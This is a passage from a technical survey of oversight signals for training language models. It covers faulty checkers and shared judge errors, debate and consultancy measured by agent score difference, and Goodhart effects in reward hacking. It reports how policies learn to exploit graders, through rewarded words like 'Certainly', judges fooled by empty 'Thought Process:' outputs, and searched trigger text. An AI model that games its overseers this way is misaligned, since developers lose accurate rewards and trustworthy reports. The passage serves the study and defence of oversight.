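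The MBPP errors seem to lack a common feature. In the arithmetic task, the same word earned the reward on every problem, so each success made it more likely on the next. A missing test rewards a particular bug in a particular function, and learning to write that bug earns no reward on other problems. Even on the problem with the largest number of real bugs of this kind, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang found were all different.

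If the errors don't reinforce one another across problems, the earlier calculation should hold, and the share of approved programs that are wrong should stay the same. In Zhang's runs, that share barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

Another possible reason is how much training changed the models. The arithmetic models went from about 20% to 90% correct with a perfect checker, while the MBPP models barely improved under either reward. A policy that changes so little has less opportunity to learn the errors that a reward reinforces. No experiment has yet varied the number of problems that share an error while keeping everything else fixed, which would separate these explanations.

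Errors made by real overseers can also share features. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language-model judge approved empty answers if they began like an explanation. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Language-model judges are probably more prone to this than unit tests, because one phrase can sway a judge on any question. The evidence is still narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

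### A search before training

These findings suggest a way to look for the dangerous errors before training starts.

1. Sample outputs from the untrained policy, as when scoring the overseer.
2. Run the cheap check on all of them. Run a stricter check on every output that the cheap one approves and on a random sample of those it rejects.
3. Read the disagreements problem by problem, and set aside those in which the stricter check is at fault.
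4. Group the remaining errors by feature, such as wording, format, length, language, type of bug or size of the answer.
5. Test each suspected feature by adding it to wrong outputs that the cheap check rejected, or removing it from wrong outputs that it approved. If the verdict changes, the feature is probably causing the error.
6. For each feature, record how often the policy produces it, on how many problems it works, how reliably it wins approval and what its conditional advantage is.

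The fourth step can fail to show that a feature is just as common among all wrong outputs as among false positives. If 30% of false positives contain a numbered list, but so do 30% of all wrong outputs, then numbered lists are not associated with false positives. The tester should compare the false positive rate among wrong outputs that have the feature to the rate among those that don't.

A feature that is common, works on most problems and has a negative conditional advantage needs fixing before training begins. A feature with a positive conditional advantage is less urgent to fix but may still stop training early. When errors are specific to individual problems, it makes sense to repair the worst tests first. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of all false positives.

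Sampling will miss some errors. If the quick check approves only four programs for a problem and all four are sound, the true share of bad approvals could be as high as 60%. The programs that Zhang's models wrote during training exposed weak tests on 74 problems that the 16-sample audit had found clean. Sampling can also miss rare features. If none of 10,000 outputs contains a feature, its true frequency could still be about 0.03%. A run as long as the arithmetic ones samples 128,000 outputs, so at that rate the feature would appear around 40 times even if training did nothing to encourage it.

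A tester can also search for triggers directly, by trying many short additions to wrong answers and keeping those that get the answers approved. Gupta and Joshi report one such search, which found text that pushed false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Retraining a judge to reject the discovered triggers prevented collapse during later training. But a new search against the retrained judges found other triggers that worked 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

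If a developer can't repair a faulty checker, occasionally using an accurate one may help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, which prevented most of the loss from rewarding "Certainly" and from accepting near misses. For "python", they needed the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work.

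### Errors that need no labels to prove

For some checkers, a tester can create outputs whose correct verdict is certain. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems and rewrote them in 43 ways. Some changes kept the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, so any rejection was a false negative. Others changed the meaning, such as adding one to the answer, so any approval was a false positive. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers this way, without any human labelling.

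The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning. Two of them were the same program with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With one of these settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Judging by the arithmetic experiments, a policy would probably learn to leave out the full stop, though training would be slower at first.

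One checker treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate for off-by-one answers was 16%, which doesn't show the cause or which problems were affected. The 10% tolerance in the arithmetic task caused the same type of error, but this tolerance is a thousand times narrower, so it would be harder for a policy to exploit unless many answers were large whole numbers.

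Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. The same checker returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the correct rewrites, but it accepted all of those. It crashed on every rewritten answer that used set or interval notation. If the training software gives zero reward after a crash, a policy gets no credit for a correct answer to such a problem unless the answer is written exactly as in the key. Counting crashes as rejections would also overstate how well the checker catches wrong answers, because it would get credit for the ones it crashed on.

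The percentages describe Xin's rewrites rather than a policy's outputs, so a tester can't use them directly as error rates. To estimate how much each fault matters, the tester needs to count how often the policy writes answers in the affected form. The method should also work on code, where renaming a variable keeps the meaning and reversing a comparison usually changes it.

### Mistakes that the overseer shares with the policy

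Comparing a quick check with a stricter one reveals errors only if the two checks miss different ones. When the policy and the overseer are both language models, the overseer may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Such mistakes can be common from the start of training because the policy already tends to make them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. Their measure extends a simpler one called error consistency:

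$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. The extended measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give it.

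Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble a good judge more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

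In experiments like those of Burns and colleagues, the strong model also gained more from its weaker supervisor on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Neither result proves that similarity is the cause. But across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, so the problem may grow as models improve.

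A judge from another developer may be no better at finding a model's errors. In an exploratory part of the MBPP study, Zhang had two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write programs and then try to tell their own correct programs from those with undetected errors. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.62 and 0.64, respectively, compared with 0.89 and 0.79 when they judged programs by the small trained model. They did no better when judging each other's programs. The stronger models' errors seem to be hard for both models to detect, whichever of them wrote the program.

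Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ carries about as much independent information as this number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be disputable, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

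More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

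The larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than the vote of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A weaker but different judge may therefore be more useful for finding suspicious outputs than for deciding which are right. When it disagrees with the main overseer, a person or a program that runs the code can determine which judge is correct. Comparing judges won't reveal errors they all make, so Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted labels.

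With such labels, a tester can check directly whether the overseer shares the policy's mistakes. The tester collects wrong answers to the same questions from the policy and from an unrelated model of similar accuracy, then compares how often the overseer approves each set. If it approves 30% of the policy's wrong answers and 15% of the other model's, a false positive rate measured on the other model would be half the rate on the policy's own answers in training.

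## Comparing oversight methods by whether they reward truth-telling

If an overseer approves too many of the policy's mistakes, a developer can try to help the overseer with debate, consultancy or critique. Researchers have usually compared these methods by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. However, a method that involves no oversight can score highest on this measure.

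Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answers to argue for on a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore be just as accurate, while a weak judge who thought for itself might do worse. But the OpenTrust judge would believe a lie just as readily, so a model trained to convince it would gain nothing by being honest.

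### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. The tester has the same model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. After each run, the tester records the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer the model defended. The agent score difference (ASD) compares the two:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

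Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after the model argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after the model argues for that one. The ASD is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, and this judge tends to favour whichever answer the model has just argued for. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

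The ASD measures for arguments what $J$ measures for pass-or-fail verdicts. If a share $p$ of the policy's arguments on a question support the false answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, then the covariance between reward and truth is $\mathrm{ASD}\times p(1-p)$. If the ASD is positive, training pushes the policy towards the truth on that question. If it is negative, training would teach the policy to lie. An average over many questions can hide negative values, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the lowest ones.

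### When judge accuracy is enough

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write their arguments at the same time. If the debaters are two copies of one model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we treat as the policy. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the ASD becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now the probability the judge gives to the truth. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.8 produces an ASD of 1.39. On any one question, the ASD and the judge's probability rank debates in the same order.

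In consultancy, by contrast, the judge in the example with 0.8 and 0.6 sides with the consultant both times, so it is right half the time, the same as chance. A policy rewarded with the judge's probabilities would still earn more by telling the truth (0.8 rather than 0.6), but rewarding it with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts would give it no incentive to do so, because it would earn the same either way.

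If the reward is a yes-or-no verdict and the model argues for each side equally often, the tester needs only judge accuracy, which then equals balanced accuracy. A judge who is right on a share $a$ of the questions therefore has a $J$ of $2a-1$ in both debate and consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the older comparisons between the two methods incorrect. That seems right for graded rewards but too strong for yes-or-no verdicts.

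### Persuasive models and models that lie on request

A method that rewards honesty in today's models may stop doing so when models become more persuasive. To look for a trend, a tester can measure the ASD for several models and compare it with each model's expected agent score. This is the average score a model would earn if it argued for the true side with probability

$$q_{\text{true}} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}$$

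The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly expected scores affect which side the model argues for. At $\beta = 0$ it always argues for the side with the higher expected score, and at very high values it picks at random. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the model argues for the truth 57% of the time, and its expected score is 0.57 × (−0.22) + 0.43 × (−0.51), or about −0.35. A more persuasive model has a score closer to zero. If the ASD rises with this score, the method rewards honesty more as models become more persuasive.

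These comparisons depend on models being able to lie convincingly when asked. Developers train most chat models to be honest, so they may lie less convincingly than a model that had learned to deceive, which would make the measured ASD too high. A requested lie may also differ from a mistake that the policy believes. The tester picks the false answer in advance, whereas the policy's own mistakes tend to fall on questions that are hard for it and probably for the judge too.

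Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K questions with one judge, GPT-4o-mini. The arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They replaced the logarithm with the Brier score, a penalty based on squared distance, because the logarithm is infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. On this scale the ASD runs from −2 to 2.

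| Method | ASD (Brier scale) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, model rewarded for agreeing with it | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 |

Debate's advantage over the judge alone is smaller than it looks. The Brier scores correspond to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of about 0.81 alone and 0.85 after a simultaneous debate. With 100 questions, that four-point difference could be due to chance.

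The low figure for consultancy is harder to attribute to chance. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the judge becomes easier to manipulate when it can question the consultant. However, only the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, so the questions may not be the whole cause. Across the five arguing models, the ASD rose with persuasiveness in debate but showed no clear trend in consultancy, though five models are too few to extrapolate from.

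### What to compare debate with

How useful debate looks depends heavily on the method it is compared with. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, says his group introduced consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, as a baseline in a study for which it hired about half of New York University's debate team. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because debate's lead over it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side on half of the questions.

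*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed training a model to be as convincing as possible, then letting it choose its side. A model trained only to convince will pick the side that is easier to defend, so if the ASD is positive, it will pick the truth even if it doesn't aim to be honest. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model without that training. Today's models mostly choose the side they believe, and the result is close to OpenTrust.

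| Baseline | What a lead over it indicates |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The arguments help the judge, or pass on information it lacked |
| Assigned consultancy | The method resists a model that argues for the wrong side |
| Open consultancy | An opponent helps even when the model usually picks the right side |
| Consultants for both sides, who never see each other's arguments | Rebuttal helps, beyond the benefit of hearing both sides |

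If the judge lacks a text that the debaters can read, a judge with full access to it gives a useful ceiling.

### Mixed results in 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early results. The judge answered the QuALITY questions without seeing the story, and a program marked each of the debaters' quotations as genuine or not. The debaters were models that wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The values of $J$ below are $2a-1$, where $a$ is the published accuracy.

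| | Model as judge | J | Person as judge | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | −0.04 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 0.08 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Debate | 76% | 0.52 | 88% | 0.76 |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it.

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each two Elo ratings (the measure of playing strength used in chess), one for arguing the true side and one for arguing the false side. The true side had an advantage, which grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. The gap between the two ratings is a forerunner of the ASD. By contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

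Comparing debate with consultancy has a weakness when the judge is a model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half of the consultants are wrong, a judge who agrees with 90% of them can't be right more than 60% of the time. Much of debate's lead therefore comes from the judge's tendency to agree with a single speaker. The human judges were less easily persuaded, and their gain from debate was smaller but still clear.

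Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the result held when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. On text tasks without hidden information, though, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone:

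- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and a judge identical to the debaters isn't weaker than they are.

Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when the model chooses its side, by selecting existing conversations in which it happened to defend the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent took the other side, the judges were much better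 at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

On the tasks with hidden articles, open consultancy still had the higher overall accuracy. This is the OpenTrust problem in real data, because the method with the more accurate judges gave the model almost no incentive to be right. Commenting on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger wrote that he saw open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs and wasn't surprised that it failed to catch mistaken ones. He also pointed out that the experiment left out the persuasiveness training his proposal depends on.

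Both studies used models that had not been trained to debate, while theorems about debate concern debaters whose training has converged. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories. Before it was trained as a judge, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with consultants too readily, 72% of the time, so they first trained it on human verdicts until its probabilities were better calibrated. Training the debaters then raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants didn't raise it.

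They also separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage by testing three forms of consultancy on 433 questions. These accuracies are averages over several stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, wrong half of the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
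| A debate | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's tendency to agree. The judge in the earlier example gives the truth 0.8 in one run and 0.4 in the other, for an average of 0.6, so it chooses correctly. Averaging gives the correct answer whenever $p_{\text{true}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{false}}$, which is also when the ASD is positive. Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy come from hearing both sides. At most two come from the debaters answering each other, and single-round debates, in which nobody can reply, were just as accurate as two-round debates.

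Training seems to have affected the debaters and consultants differently. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much text from the story as before training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, the debaters' win rates correlated almost perfectly with those under the original judge (0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that training had partly tuned them to persuade the original judge in particular.

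Together, these studies show that debate is good at getting hidden evidence to a judge and at protecting a judge that accepts whatever it is told. They give much less support to the original hope that an opponent's objections would help a judge reason about evidence it can already see.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returns to tasks without hidden information and changes the form of the debate. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree and explains why. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to defend a position it thinks is false, and errors in the solutions are the model's own mistakes rather than lies written on request. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends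 its solution without a critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Programs could check every solution. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, how much the judge's macro-F1 improved under debate compared with consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

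| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
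| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false negatives stayed roughly level. These figures seem to be percentages of all verdicts, because if they were percentages of wrong solutions only, the drop would be too small to produce the 21- to 25-point rise that Elasky and colleagues report in the F1 score for wrong solutions. If about a third of the solutions are wrong, the false positive rate as defined earlier fell by roughly 20 to 30 points, and $J$ rose by about as much.

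The large Qwen pairing improved by 14.0 points with the original judge prompt, but by 7.3 with a simpler one. The original prompt urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct solutions in consultancy and so lowered the baseline. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the reliable one, but they didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

Further rounds of argument added nothing. In the pairings that improved, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that, when the goal is a single verdict, one independent critique is a substitute for a debate that takes less computation. They didn't test reinforcement learning with debate, where longer exchanges might still be useful.

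### Two questions to ask before using a critic

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a developer ask two questions before relying on a critic for rewards.

**Does the critic classify solutions better than the judge does alone?** The tester has both label the same solutions with known answers and compares their macro-F1. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, it scored slightly lower than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points higher (small Qwen), so the judge had almost nothing to gain. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough, because that was true of the critics in all five pairings.

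To see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, the tester runs some short debates and reads the judge's reasoning. The judge is checking if it works through the critic's counterexample rather than only summarising both sides. Among its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% after consultancy, 31% after debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening statement.

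*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account by the same researchers, gives an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out only values of $s$ below $n$. The smallest possible sum is actually $2n-1$, when every other node is a child of the root, because the root's subtree has $n$ nodes and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees has one. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that the sum can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

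In the other example, the proposer's program gave the wrong output for $n=0$, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. Its table of checks listed a special case for zero that the program did not contain.

When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic would do about as well, which would amount to OpenTrust with the critic as the trusted model. The high rates of checking suggest that these judges did more than copy. But every critic argued for the verdict it had reached, so the results don't show whether a dishonest critic would have lost. A tester could find out by telling the critic to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones, then checking whether the judge follows it less often than an honest critic. The critic is also a copy of the proposer and may miss the same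 mistakes. It mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and a judge who follows it will repeat those errors.

Five pairings are very few for identifying what makes debate work. A measure that ranked them at random would have a one in ten chance of putting the three successes ahead of the two failures, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether the failure of only one would prevent a gain. The three successes include the strongest models and all the puzzles, so general ability or task type could explain part of the pattern. Elasky and colleagues therefore describe their explanation as a hypothesis and advise developers to repeat both checks on their own tasks.

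## Checking the signal while a model is trained against it

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly only because the overseer overrates them. The signal can therefore stop tracking the truth even if the overseer never changes.

### How selection weakens a correlation

Best-of-N selection shows the effect without the complications of training. Suppose that the scores and true values of a policy's outputs follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is 1.77 on average, so that is the expected score of the best-scoring output out of 16. Its expected true value is 0.6 times as high:

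$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{highest } S \text{ of } 16] = 0.6 \times 1.766 \approx 1.06$$

With a perfect signal, the gain would have been the full 1.77. The other 0.71 is overrating, which occurs because an output is more likely to rank first when the overseer's error raises its score.

If the signal's errors are normally distributed, sampling more outputs always helps, but the signal becomes less informative about the outputs that are selected. The correlation between score and true value is only about 0.28 among the top sixteenth of outputs by score, and about 0.23 among the top hundredth. The overseer hasn't become less accurate, but these outputs all have similar scores, so the scores explain little of the difference in quality.

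The gain can disappear if the overseer occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose each score is the true value plus an independent error, and compare two kinds of error that both give a correlation of 0.6 between score and true value. One is normally distributed. The other follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often. The table gives the expected true value of the output with the highest score.

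| Outputs to choose from | Normal errors | Errors with frequent extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.06 | about 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | about 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.92 | 0.04 |

An output with a very high score is usually good, though overrated, if the overseer's errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are common, the score more likely comes from a single huge error, and the output is probably no better than average. The two kinds of overseer look almost the same when a developer chooses from 16 outputs, so the developer could not tell from a small test before training which kind of error is present.

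Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. Then raising the score threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outputs back to what it was before selection. If the errors instead have light enough tails, the average true value keeps rising, as long as there is no limit to how good an output can be.

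Developers usually base the penalty for moving away from the starting model on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty on divergence from the original policy can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a new policy matches the original except that, with probability $c/t$, it produces outputs that score about $t$. Its average score is then about $c$ higher. If the original policy produced such outputs with probability $q$, the divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q}$. For a heavy-tailed distribution, $\log(1/q)$ can grow more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. The new policy can therefore reach any average score while remaining almost identical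 to the original and no more useful. The proof establishes only that such policies exist, so training might not find them.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of the problem in two real reward models. They examined both models' scores for 30,000 random strings of text, and one model's scores for 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The distributions appeared light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on strings so improbable that a policy would have to diverge a great deal to produce them. But in the theory, light-tailed errors are safe only if they are also independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think they are not in practice. A pass-or-fail overseer can't make enormous errors, because its scores are only 0 or 1, but training can still produce a policy that mainly exploits the overseer's systematic errors.

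### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) documented this kind of failure in language models and called it overoptimization. As Kwa and colleagues recount, performance on the true objective began to fall once training had moved the policy too far from its starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the pattern into a definition with two parts:

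- A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, usually the one before training.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy does.

The first part excludes rewards that were never related to the target. The second sets a clear but demanding threshold. If a policy improves, peaks and then loses most of its gains, this definition does not count it as reward hacking as long as it stays above its starting point. The broader definition used so far would, because the signal rose while performance on the target fell.

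Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a small grid world, and in RLHF, where they used a large reward model as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the truth under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward. In RLHF, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty strength they found, and to 16.94 with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence.

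They also derived how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. For single responses, their bound is

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\sigma_T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

Here $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, $\Delta T$ and $\Delta S$ are the changes in average true value and score, and $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are their standard deviations under the base policy. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the base policy.

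For best-of-N selection, $\chi^2$ equals $N^2/(2N-1)-1$. With $r = 0.6$ and normally distributed scores, choosing the best of seven samples raises the score by 1.35, just above the 1.33 that the bound requires. Choosing the best of eight raises it by 1.42, below the required 1.45. A correlation of 0.6 thus guarantees an improvement only up to seven samples. The actual result may be much better than the guarantee, as it is with normal errors, but only new measurements can show this.

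### A weak judge, with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took such measurements throughout training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts are the reward. The 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy is a separate study and involved no training.

The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which Kenton and colleagues withheld from the judge and used to measure accuracy. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

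The experiment compared three rewards. In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and gave eight independent verdicts, and the reward was the share in favour. In debate, the same policy also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before ruling. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so the two competed. The third reward came from the answer key and served as a ceiling.

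| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds | Stays stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. A change in the share of right answers can also lower the MCC, but the effect would be small here. For an overseer with a constant true positive rate of 0.85 and false positive rate of 0.20, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73% lowers the MCC only from 0.64 to 0.62.

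From the peaks, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45$$

This figure is uncertain. The ceiling comes from a single training run. If its true value were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its own interval, it would have recovered less than a quarter. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

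Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would probably be in practice. Finding its peak requires reference labels, and a developer without them would probably train past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stable accuracy more important than the two-point difference.

Slower training may explain part of this stability. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. At a given step, the baseline policy had therefore been optimized more strongly for reward. Slower learning would delay a decline, but it doesn't readily explain why debate reached a higher peak.

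#### When the judge is weaker

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline's accuracy collapsed sooner. Debate slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a single critique.

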